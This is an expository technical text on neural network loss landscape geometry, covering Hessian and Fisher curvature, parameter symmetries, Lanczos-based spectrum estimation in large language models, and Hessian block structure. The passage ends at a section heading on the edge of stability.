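# Loss landscape geometry and how trained neural networks respond to parameter perturbations

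## Parameters, loss and the ways to perturb a trained network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights through many small corrections until the network predicts well. Researchers who study loss landscape geometry examine the settings of the weights close to the one training reached. They measure how much worse the predictions get when the weights shift a little, and identify which shifts make no difference.

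The term "loss landscape" comes from picturing every possible setting of a network's weights as a point on a map, where height represents how badly the network predicts. Training is then a walk downhill that ends at or near the bottom of a valley. The picture is useful, but a map has two dimensions, while the weight space of Pythia-1B, a fairly small, openly released language model, has about a billion. A valley floor in such a space can itself have a great many dimensions, and much of the research on loss landscapes concerns how many it has and why.

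### Weights, loss and gradient

Write $\theta$ for the list of all $d$ weights of a network. The space of all such lists is parameter space, and a trained network is a single point $\theta^*$ in it. For an input $x$ the network gives every possible output $y$ a probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$. The usual penalty for one example is the negative log-likelihood of the correct output,

$$\ell(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

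which is zero if the network was certain and right, 0.69 if it gave the correct output a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. The loss is the average of this penalty, and there are two averages to keep apart, as Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, set out. The population loss $L$ runs over the whole distribution that the data come from, which nobody has. The empirical loss $L_n$ runs over the $n$ examples at hand. Theorems tend to concern the former and experiments the latter.

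The gradient $\nabla L$ is the list of the loss's $d$ first derivatives, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent steps the other way, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L$, with a small step size $\eta$. Stochastic gradient descent does the same with a gradient estimated from a small random sample of examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Pythia-1B is popular with researchers partly because its makers released 154 checkpoints, saved at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000.

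### The parts of a transformer

Pythia-1B is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. This is called next-token prediction. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the token that actually came next.

The model keeps one vector for each position. Each layer takes these vectors as input, computes an update and adds it back, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and the updates from all earlier layers. This running sum is called the residual stream, a term that later work takes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

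Attention heads and MLP layers write to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It scores how well a "query" computed at the current position matches a "key" at each earlier one, and copies a mixture of "values" in proportion to the scores. It has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, the last of which writes the mixture into the residual stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting hidden unit, and multiplies by a second matrix. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

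Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) treat each head and each MLP as a component with its own weights, and perturb the 144 components one at a time. Researchers also study components by ablation, which means deleting a component's output or replacing it with a fixed value to see which predictions get worse. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task.

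### The loss close to a trained point

Move the weights from $\theta^*$ to $\theta^*+\delta$. If the move is small, a Taylor expansion gives the new loss:

$$L(\theta^*+\delta) = L(\theta^*) + \nabla L(\theta^*)^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + O(\|\delta\|^3).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the $d\times d$ matrix of second derivatives. At an exact minimum the gradient is zero, so the middle term drops out and, to second order, $H$ alone determines how the loss changes nearby.

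Because $H$ is symmetric, it has $d$ mutually perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\mu_i$, which are easier to interpret than its $d^2$ entries. Writing the move as $\delta=\sum_i a_i v_i$ turns the quadratic term into $\tfrac12\sum_i \mu_i a_i^2$, with no cross terms. Each eigenvector is a direction in which the loss rises independently of the others, and its eigenvalue sets how steeply. If a rise in loss of 0.01 is tolerable, the weights can move by 0.01 along a direction with eigenvalue 200 and by 1 along a direction with eigenvalue 0.02. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss falls in that direction, so the point is not a minimum.

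This expansion can be unreliable because real training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, and because the quadratic term is sometimes accurate only in a very small region. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) give the one-weight example $L(w)=c^2w^2+w^4$, with $c$ small, in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. If $c=0.01$, the quadratic term predicts a loss of one millionth at $w=0.1$, but the true loss is about a hundred times that.

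### Comparing the network with itself: KL divergence and the Fisher matrix

The loss measures predictions against data. For many purposes it is cleaner to measure them against the predictions of the original trained network. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Let $K(\delta)$ be the divergence from $p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)$ to $p_{\theta^*+\delta}(\cdot\mid x)$, averaged over inputs. Then $\delta=0$ is an exact minimum of $K$ at any checkpoint, however unfinished the training, which is why Ji and colleagues use it. Bushnaq and colleagues have a further reason for measuring this way (they use a squared difference of outputs, but the argument is the same). Two networks can have equal loss and make different mistakes. $L$ does not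 distinguish them, and $K$ does.

To find the curvature of $K$, expand $\log p_{\theta^*+\delta}$ in $\delta$ and put it into the definition. The zeroth-order terms cancel, which leaves

$$K(\delta) = -\,\delta^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log p]\;-\;\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2\log p]\,\delta+\dots$$

where the average runs over inputs and over outputs $y$ drawn from the model itself. The first average is zero, because $\sum_y p\,\nabla\log p=\sum_y\nabla p=\nabla\sum_y p$, and probabilities always sum to one. For the second, use $\nabla^2\log p = \nabla^2p/p-\nabla\log p\,\nabla\log p^\top$. The piece with $\nabla^2 p/p$ averages to zero for the same reason, and so

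$$K(\delta)=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta+O(\|\delta\|^3),\qquad F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p\;\nabla\log p^\top\big].$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which is the Hessian of the KL divergence from the model's own predictions. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) starts from this identity. KL divergence is not symmetric, but *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) points out that swapping its two arguments gives the same quadratic term, so the order does not matter for small parameter changes.

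For example, a model of a coin flip with one weight $\theta$ might predict heads with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The derivative of the log-probability is $1-p$ for heads and $-p$ for tails, and averaging the squares over the model's predictions gives $F=p(1-p)$. $F$ falls from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to 0.0099 at $p=0.99$, so the same small change to the weight changes the predicted distribution far less when the model is confident.

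$F$ and $H$ both average the second derivatives of $-\log p$, but $F$ uses outputs drawn from the model's own predictions, while $H$ uses the outputs in the data. For the common losses, $H$ equals $F$ plus a remainder in which every term has a prediction error as a factor, so the two are equal when the network fits its data perfectly. $F$ never has a negative eigenvalue, but $H$ can.

Many papers compute the "empirical Fisher", which takes the same outer product of gradients but uses the training labels instead of outputs sampled from the model. Kunstner and colleagues show that this matrix need not capture curvature at all, and that some authors call it the Fisher. In the coin example, with $p=0.99$ and every training example heads, the empirical Fisher is $(1-p)^2=0.0001$, about a hundredth of the true Fisher, even though the model fits its data nearly perfectly.

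### Two weights, one constraint

The loss $L(u,v)=(u+v)^2$ depends on two weights. Raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so its minima form the line $v=-u$. All four entries of the Hessian are 2. Its eigenvalues are 4, along the direction in which both weights rise equally, and 0, along the line of minima. The data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. With a hundred weights, the loss $(\theta_1+\dots+\theta_{100})^2$ still constrains only their sum, so the Hessian has 99 independent directions with eigenvalue zero.

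The rate at which the volume of the low-loss region shrinks with the tolerance $\epsilon$ gives the same count, as Ji and colleagues illustrate with this loss. Within a window of fixed size, the points with $(u+v)^2<\epsilon$ form a strip whose area shrinks like $\epsilon^{1/2}$. If the loss were $u^2+v^2$, which constrains both weights, the region would be a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$. Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 shrinks the strip's area by a factor of 10 and the disc's by a factor of 100. The exponent, one half per constraint here, is the local learning coefficient in its simplest case.

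A direction with zero second derivative is called degenerate, but the loss can still change along it. The loss $w^4$ has zero curvature at its minimum and rises on either side. The loss $u^2v^2$ is minimised along both axes, and every direction is degenerate at the origin, yet a diagonal step from there raises the loss. The number of zero eigenvalues of $H$ is therefore only an upper bound on the number of directions that leave the loss unchanged, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn against relying on the Hessian's rank alone in such cases.

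### Where the freedom comes from in real networks

Some flat directions come from the architecture, whatever the training data. A ReLU unit with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weights $a$ contributes $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x+b)$ to the next layer. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing $a$ by $\alpha$ leaves this contribution unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the rule in this form. Each hidden ReLU unit therefore adds one direction in parameter space along which the network's function stays the same. The rescaling does change the Hessian, however. With $\alpha=10$, the network becomes ten times as sensitive to the outgoing weights. The Hessian's eigenvalues therefore depend on which parameter values represent the function, as well as on the function itself.

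An attention head's weights can change in far more ways without affecting its output. In the standard formula, the attention scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$, so inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two factors leaves the scores unchanged. The same is true of $W_V$ and $W_O$. A head of width 64 therefore typically has $64^2=4{,}096$ free directions in each pair. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues these and other cases.

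Permuting the hidden units of a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Unlike a continuous symmetry, a permutation cannot be made arbitrarily small. Zhao and colleagues stress that permutations create separate copies of a minimum (a layer of ten distinct units has 3,628,800 orderings) and do not flatten the valley around any one of them. A Hessian computed at one copy therefore does not show that the others exist.

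If a ReLU unit's input is negative on every example, its output is always zero and its outgoing weights can take any value. Whether a unit is dead in this sense can depend on the data. Bushnaq and colleagues describe three other kinds of freedom that can also depend on the data. First, if one unit's activation is always twice another's on the training data, the next layer can shift weight from one to the other with no effect, which is essentially the same freedom as in $(u+v)^2$. Second, the later layers may ignore some combination of a layer's outputs, so weights that alter only that combination are free. Third, two ReLU units may switch on for exactly the same examples, in which case they act as a small linear network and their weights can mix. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for directions that are degenerate on some inputs and matter on others, as one would expect if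 different parts of the weights serve different tasks.

Nobody has a complete list of the parameter changes that leave a network's function the same. For tanh networks, theorems show that, under certain conditions, permutations and sign flips are the only such changes. ReLU networks can have further hidden symmetries, and Zhao and colleagues report that the number of directions in which the parameters can move without changing the function can vary even among parameter settings that compute the same function.

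### Four kinds of probe

The most direct method is to differentiate the loss and study the eigenvalues of $H$ or $F$. For a billion weights, the matrix has $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers estimate its spectrum without constructing the full matrix.

A second approach is to move the weights a finite distance, at random or along a path to another trained network, and evaluate the loss there. For small random moves, this measures the same thing as the first approach. If every weight receives independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $r$, the loss at a minimum rises on average by $\tfrac12r^2$ times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues (for $(u+v)^2$, by $2r^2$). Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so the cubic terms average to zero and the next correction grows as $r^4$. To compare moves across weights, Ji and colleagues measure each one relative to the typical size of the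 entries in the same weight matrix, since a shift of 0.01 may have little effect in one matrix but ruin the network in another.

Another way to perturb the network is to sample weights from the tempered posterior, which has density proportional to $e^{-n\beta L(\theta)}\pi(\theta)$. Here $\pi$ is a prior, and the inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution concentrates on weights with low loss. Samples spread farther along flat directions than along steep ones. With a quadratic loss and a flat prior, the variance along the Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu_i$ is $1/(n\beta\mu_i)$.

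The remaining probe changes the data rather than the weights. Mixing a little of another distribution into the training distribution, such as slightly more computer code, alters the whole loss surface. A susceptibility is the rate at which the average of some quantity over the sampled weights shifts in response.

The reasoning behind these last two comes from statistical physics. A physicist cannot follow every atom in a magnet, but can apply a weak field and learn about the magnet's internal structure from how averages respond. Elliott and Murfet apply the same method to neural networks, with weights in place of atomic states and loss in place of energy. Bayesian statistics gives a reason to sample from the distribution defined by the exponential of the loss. At $\beta=1$, with the empirical loss, this is the ordinary posterior, which describes what one should believe about the weights after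 seeing the data.

Interpretability researchers try to work out which algorithm a trained network runs. They find circuits mostly by hand, for one task and one checkpoint at a time, and the result can depend on which ablation they choose. Geometric measurements are useful to them because they can be run automatically on every component and checkpoint. Ji and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a change in geometry does not by itself show which computation has changed.

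## The Hessian spectrum and how it is measured

The Hessian's eigenvalues form its spectrum. For Pythia-1B, storing the matrix's $10^{18}$ entries at four bytes each would take four exabytes, or two if each symmetric pair is stored once. An Nvidia H200 GPU has 140 gigabytes of memory, so holding even the two-exabyte version would take about 14 million of them. Computing the eigenvalues with the textbook method would then take on the order of $d^3=10^{27}$ operations.

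### Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

Most questions about the spectrum need only the product of $H$ with a chosen vector $z$, and this product is cheap. Take the gradient, form its dot product with $z$, and differentiate again:

$$Hz=\nabla_\theta\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta)^\top z\big).$$

The quantity in brackets is a single number, so backpropagation can find its derivative with respect to every weight in one backward pass. For the loss $(u+v)^2$ and $z=(1,0)$, both entries of the gradient are $2(u+v)$, so the dot product is also $2(u+v)$. Differentiating it with respect to $u$ and $v$ gives $(2,2)$, the first column of $H$. Barak Pearlmutter published the method in 1994. The computation it requires grows in proportion to $d$, compared with $d^2$ for the full matrix.

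Power iteration uses these products to find the top eigenvalue. It starts from a random $z$ and repeats

$$z\leftarrow \frac{Hz}{\|Hz\|}.$$

Each round multiplies the part of $z$ along eigenvector $i$ by $\mu_i$, so $z$ gradually aligns with the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. If the second-largest eigenvalue is 90% as large, fifty rounds cut the relative share of its eigenvector in $z$ by a factor of about 200. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) estimates the largest eigenvalue in absolute value as $\|Hz\|$, which gives its size but not its sign. If that eigenvalue is negative, the result is not the sharpness. Computing $z^\top Hz$ at the end gives the sign.

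### Estimating the whole spectrum

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates how many eigenvalues lie in each range. For a random vector $z$ of length one,

$$z^\top H^k z=\sum_i (z^\top v_i)^2\,\mu_i^k .$$

Each squared overlap $(z^\top v_i)^2$ averages $1/d$, so this is an estimate of the average of $\mu_i^k$ over the spectrum, its $k$-th moment. Enough moments pin down the shape of a distribution. Computing $H^kz$ directly is numerically hopeless, because (as in power iteration) every power soon points along the top eigenvector. The Lanczos algorithm extracts the same information from vectors that it keeps perpendicular:

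1. Draw a random vector $q_1$ of length one.
2. Compute $Hq_k$ and record $\alpha_k=q_k^\top Hq_k$.
3. Subtract from $Hq_k$ its parts along $q_k$ and $q_{k-1}$. Record the length of the remainder as $\beta_k$, and rescale the remainder to length one to get $q_{k+1}$.
4. After $m$ rounds, build an $m\times m$ matrix $T$ with the $\alpha$'s on the diagonal and the $\beta$'s directly above and below it.
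5. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $T$, which takes almost no time.

The eigenvalues of $T$ are called Ritz values. Each represents a group of eigenvalues of $H$, and the squared first entry of its eigenvector in $T$ estimates the group's share of the spectrum. With $m=1$, the single Ritz value estimates the average eigenvalue. With $m$ rounds, the estimate matches the first $2m-1$ moments of the spectrum when each eigenvalue is weighted by the random vector's squared component along the corresponding eigenvector of $H$.

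Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) applied the method to large image classifiers in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*. They blurred each Ritz value into a narrow bell curve and averaged the results over several random vectors. On a network of 15,910 weights, small enough to compute the spectrum exactly, the area between the estimated and true curves was 0.0012. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs, processing one random vector took about half as much computing time as training the network.

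As $m$ grows, rounding errors make the vectors $q_k$ stop being perpendicular, and the algorithm returns duplicate eigenvalues, called "ghosts". Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, found several ghosts after only 25 rounds on a 1.5-billion-weight model. Storing every $q_k$ and repeatedly making the vectors perpendicular again fixes this, but it takes a lot of memory. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, stored all 1,200 vectors for a 168-million-weight model, which took about 750 gigabytes spread over 16 GPUs.

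They ran 1,200 rounds because more rounds resolve smaller eigenvalues. By their rule of thumb, $m$ rounds resolve eigenvalues down to about $1/m^2$ of the largest, so 1,200 rounds reach eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest. Most published spectra of very large models use about ten rounds, which resolve eigenvalues only down to about one hundredth of the largest. Everything below that merges into a lump near zero.

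### Where the curvature comes from

For one example, let $f(\theta)$ be the network's $C$ raw output scores, $J$ the $C\times d$ matrix of their first derivatives, and $g$ the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores. By the chain rule the gradient is $J^\top g$. Both factors depend on the weights, so differentiating again gives two terms:

$$\nabla^2\ell=\underbrace{J^\top A\,J}_{\text{Gauss–Newton}}+\underbrace{\sum_{c=1}^{C} g_c\,\nabla^2 f_c}_{\text{residual}},\qquad A=\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial f^2}.$$

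Averaging over examples gives $H=G+R$. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ is the curvature that would remain if the scores were linear in the weights. The residual $R$ comes from the scores' nonlinear dependence on the weights. For softmax probabilities $p_c$ and cross-entropy loss, $g_c=p_c-y_c$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct output and 0 otherwise, and $A=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. In this case $G$ equals the Fisher matrix $F$, which is positive semidefinite, so any negative curvature in $H$ must come from $R$.

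$G$ accounts for most of the flatness. Each example can add curvature in at most $C-1$ directions, so $G$ must have many zero eigenvalues when the network has far more weights than $C-1$ times the number of examples. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) made this argument for networks with one output, where $N$ examples leave $G$ with at least $d-N$ zero eigenvalues. The structure of $G$ also suggests why a few eigenvalues might be much larger than the rest. If all pictures of cats produce similar output gradients, their contributions add up along one direction, with one such direction per class.

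$R$ can be small because the prediction errors are small or because they cancel. If the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, the errors $p_c-y_c$ average to zero for each input, and so does $R$. For language models, $R$ can be small only if the errors cancel, because individual errors stay large. Across the runs that Meterez and colleagues trained, the loss approaches a floor near 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 8% for the correct token.

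### A bulk and a few outliers

Sagun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, found a "bulk" of eigenvalues packed around zero, which depended on the architecture, and a few scattered far above it, which depended on the data. Later work set out to explain this pattern. In a 2017 follow-up, Sagun and colleagues tested whether the outliers were linked to classes. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 30 units to classify points drawn from $k$ clusters, for $k=2$, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Each time, $k$ eigenvalues lay above the visible gap between the bulk and the outliers. Negative eigenvalues remained after training had stalled, though they were much smaller in magnitude than the outliers.

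Measurements on larger image classifiers mostly agreed. Meterez and colleagues credit Vardan Papyan's papers of 2018 to 2020, along with Ghorbani's, with establishing that the number of outliers is roughly the number of classes. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that the large negative eigenvalues present at initialisation disappeared within the first 1% of training steps. In networks with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using the statistics of the current batch, they found that the outliers were almost absent, so the architecture affects the outliers even when the classes stay the same.

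Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Dissecting Hessian*, studied the eigenvectors layer by layer. The top eigenvectors of different models overlapped surprisingly strongly, and they were close to low rank when reshaped to match the layer's weight matrix. Both facts follow if a layer's Hessian is approximately a Kronecker product of two small matrices, which is the assumption behind K-FAC. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) theoretically derives a similar split between bulk and outliers for a simplified network. The bulk keeps the shape of a random matrix's spectrum (a generalised Marchenko–Pastur law) throughout gradient descent, and learning appears only as outliers that emerge from it.

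### Spectra of language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, so one might expect its Hessian to have tens of thousands of outliers. Meterez and colleagues could check this in transformers they trained on three billion tokens of web text with a vocabulary of 8,192, using batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. At the two smaller batch sizes, the spectrum split into a head and a tail at about the 8,192nd eigenvalue. The head's eigenvectors lay largely in the unembedding, the final matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for each token. At those batch sizes, the number of outliers therefore still roughly matched the number of classes, but there were about eight thousand rather than a few.

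The break disappeared at a batch size of 1,024. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient, and Meterez and colleagues rescaled the Hessian in the same way before computing these spectra. They attribute the break's disappearance to this rescaling, which they say cancels the head entirely when batches are large.

Below the head, the measured eigenvalues fell off as a power law instead of clustering at zero, with the $i$-th proportional to about $i^{-0.96}$ for $G$ and $i^{-0.65}$ for $H$. The tail exponent did not depend on the batch size or on Adam's rescaling. The tail's eigenvectors spread over the types of layer roughly in proportion to their number of weights. A tail like this looks like a spike at zero on a linear plot, but its sum is not negligible. With an exponent near one, the eigenvalues ranked from 100,000 to a million add up to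 about as much as those ranked from a million to ten million. Random noise in the weights raises the loss in proportion to the sum of the eigenvalues, so these weak directions together have a significant effect on the loss, although each has a negligible effect alone.

The most negative eigenvalues of the rescaled Hessian had eigenvectors almost entirely in the first matrix of the MLP layers. At a batch size of 1,024, these eigenvalues were much larger in magnitude than the positive ones. Meterez and colleagues suspect that nearly dead hidden units are the cause. Such a unit rarely receives a gradient, so Adam's running estimate of gradient size shrinks towards zero, and dividing by it inflates the curvature. If they are right, these outliers reflect the optimiser as much as the loss surface. Negative eigenvalues also complicate other uses of the spectrum. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize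 Better With Scale* (2025) uses the trace of $H^{1/2}$ in a bound on generalisation, so it shifts the whole spectrum upwards until no eigenvalue is negative.

Meterez and colleagues tested how far from a checkpoint this curvature remains accurate. They replaced the true loss with a quadratic built from $G$, continued training for another tenth of the run, and checked when the predicted fall in loss differed from the real one by more than 10%. With a batch size of 64, the quadratic stayed accurate for 8.4% of the training budget when they started at the 90% mark, but failed almost immediately when they started halfway through. With a constant learning rate instead of a decaying one, the match was poor even late in training. The spectrum of a mid-training checkpoint therefore describes the loss over a much smaller neighborhood than the spectrum of a finished model does.

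### Seventy billion weights and more

The second backward pass is hard to run on the largest models. Their weights are spread over many GPUs, and the standard software for this, Fully Sharded Data Parallel, discards the computation graph needed for the second pass. HessFormer avoids this problem by assigning whole layers to different GPUs, but this leaves most of the GPUs idle at any moment.

Granziol measured the Hessian spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model using ten Lanczos rounds and one random vector. On Wikipedia text, the Ritz values ran from about $-82{,}000$ to $21{,}000$. Nearly all the spectral weight was at 0.0145. The other nine Ritz values had a combined weight of $7\times10^{-10}$, which corresponds to roughly fifty directions out of seventy billion. On news text, nearly all the weight was at $10^{-6}$ instead. Ten rounds are too few to determine whether most directions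 are exactly flat or only very nearly flat, and Granziol leaves the question open.

The large negative values are odd for a trained model, since they mean that the loss would fall steeply in those directions. Tests on Pythia-12B suggest that they depend partly on the choice of text. The negative eigenvalues disappeared when Granziol used more of the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. They remained on a Wikipedia set that he treats as outside the training data, however much of it he used. The 70-billion-weight model, whose training data are unknown, had large negative outliers on the Pile too.

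Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, dispense with the second backward pass. They approximate the product from two ordinary gradients:

$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon z)-\nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon z)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Each GPU adds $\varepsilon z$ to its own share of the weights and computes a gradient as in normal training. It then subtracts $2\varepsilon z$ from those weights, computes a second gradient, and subtracts that from the first. No GPU has to hold more of the weights at once than training already requires. On a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, each Hessian-vector product took 22 seconds, compared with 90 for HessFormer.

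The best step size $\varepsilon$ balances two errors. Neglecting higher derivatives causes an error that scales as $\varepsilon^2$. Rounding causes an error that scales as $\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}$ is the relative precision of the arithmetic, because the two gradients become almost identical as the step shrinks. The best step therefore scales as $\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}^{1/3}$ and leaves an error that scales as $\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}^{2/3}$. For fp32, the standard 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, Granziol and Juarev put the best step at $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ and the error at about $10^{-5}$. For bf16, a 16-bit format with two or three digits, they put the best step at $10^{-1}$ and the error at $10^{-2}$.

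In practice the window of usable $\varepsilon$ was lower. On Pythia-160M, clear outliers appeared for $\varepsilon$ between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, while at $10^{-5}$ and at $10^{-2}$ the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Neither storing the Lanczos vectors in bf16, with the scalar arithmetic still in fp32, nor using 30 times as much data changed the results much. Pythia-1.4B gave a more consistent spectrum across the window than Pythia-160M. Granziol and Juarev conclude that curvature becomes more stable with scale, though two models are weak evidence for a trend.

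The largest model they tested is OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, using Wikipedia text in sequences of 64 tokens. They ran ten Lanczos iterations with $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ and no reorthogonalisation. The spectrum again had extremely large negative eigenvalues. They take this as a sign that the model has not memorised the text and suggest a connection with hallucination, but they call the plot only indicative because the training data is not public.

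Rounding in the weights is also a reason for caution. A unit vector over 120 billion weights has typical entries of about $3\times10^{-6}$, so a step of $10^{-4}$ along it changes a typical weight by about $3\times10^{-10}$. Neighbouring fp32 numbers near 0.02, a common size for a weight, are about $2\times10^{-9}$ apart, so many of the changes would be lost to rounding. The error estimate above covers rounding in the gradients but not in the weights.

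### Whether the Hessian is block-diagonal

Many methods in optimisation, compression and data attribution treat the Hessian as block-diagonal, meaning they keep the curvature within each layer and set all interactions between layers to zero. Granziol and Juarev tested this approximation by drawing a random vector $z$, computing $Hz$, and taking the entries for one layer. They then set $z$ to zero outside that layer and computed the product again. If layers did not interact, that layer's entries would be the same in both products.

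| | Qwen-0.6B, Wikipedia text | DeepSeek coder 1.3B, fine-tuned on code |
|---|---|---|
| Layers compared | 28 | 24 |
| Absolute error | 0.082 ± 0.054 | 0.0044 ± 0.0044 |
| Relative error | 0.941 ± 0.059 | 1.214 ± 0.150 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.311 ± 0.120 | 0.004 ± 0.127 |

Guessing that the product is zero would give a relative error of 1. The block-diagonal approximation is only slightly more accurate than that guess for Qwen, and less accurate for the coding model. Only the coding model's last layer had a substantially higher cosine.

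The Qwen column is more reliable than the coding model's. A layer's part of $Hz$ is the sum of a contribution from its own weights and one from all the others. The entries of $z$ are random, so the second contribution is as likely to point along the first as against it. On average, then, the relative error $e$ should stay below 1 and the cosine should be about $\sqrt{1-e^2}$. For Qwen that predicts 0.34, close to the measured 0.31. If the second contribution is spread evenly over the other 27 layers, a typical block linking two layers is about half as large as a layer's own block. The coding model's error of 1.21 and cosine of zero do not fit the prediction. Two unrelated vectors would produce such values, which suggests that noise in the finite differences swamped the signal. Computing the same product twice would show whether it did. Until someone does this, the case for strong coupling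 between layers rests mainly on the Qwen result.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that in randomly initialised linear models and networks with one hidden layer, parts of the Hessian become block-diagonal as the number of classes $C$ grows. Relative to the diagonal blocks, the off-diagonal blocks shrink as $1/C$ in the output layer and as $1/\sqrt C$ in the hidden layer. They expect the result to be relevant to language models too, since these have vocabularies of 30,000 tokens or more.

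Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of a block. Dong and colleagues put the weights of one hidden unit or one output class in each block, and their theorems compare units within a layer. Granziol and Juarev treat each transformer layer as a block and measure the coupling between layers. The measures also differ. Dong and colleagues compare the sizes of individual blocks, but a matrix that looks diagonal when plotted may not act like a diagonal matrix, because many small off-diagonal entries can add up. For example, when a row with 1 on the diagonal and a million other entries of size 0.01 with random signs multiplies a random vector, the other entries contribute about ten times as much as the diagonal one.

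*Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) shows that attention makes the query and key weights interact with the value weights, because the attention scores multiply the values. Separate heads do not make the Hessian block-diagonal, since they read the same input and feed the same loss. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) nonetheless counts the heads' parallel computation as a further source of block structure, and finds that transformer Hessians resemble those of MLPs. Both can be true if each interaction is weak.

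There is less dispute that the blocks differ from one another. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) derives the exact Hessian of a complete transformer layer and bounds the curvature of its parts. It builds on earlier work that found markedly different curvature in the query, key and value weights. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* reports very different spectra for different blocks of a transformer and links the differences to how well optimizers train the model. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) kept up with Adam on problems whose blocks had similar spectra, such as convolutional image networks, but fell behind where the spectra differed. SGD applies one step size to every block, so a step small enough for the block with the highest curvature is too small for those with low curvature.

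## Sharpness during training and its link to generalisation

A step size that suits most directions in parameter space can be too large for the direction with the highest curvature. The maximum curvature at which training remains stable can be calculated from the step size, and networks tend to end up close to this limit during training. A trained network's sharpness therefore depends heavily on its optimiser's settings. This complicates the older idea that flat solutions predict better on new data.

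### The stability limit

Let $x$ be the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$, so that the loss in this direction is $\tfrac12\mu x^2$. The gradient is $\mu x$, and one step of gradient descent gives

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta\mu x=(1-\eta\mu)\,x .$$

The distance shrinks only if $1-\eta\mu$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which requires $0<\mu<2/\eta$. With a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 150, each step overshoots the minimum but halves the distance to it. At 210, each step overshoots and increases the distance by 10%, so after fifty steps the weights are 117 times as far from the minimum as at the start. On a quadratic loss, this rule applies separately along each eigenvector, with its eigenvalue as $\mu$, so the run is stable only if the largest eigenvalue is below $2/\eta$.

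### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

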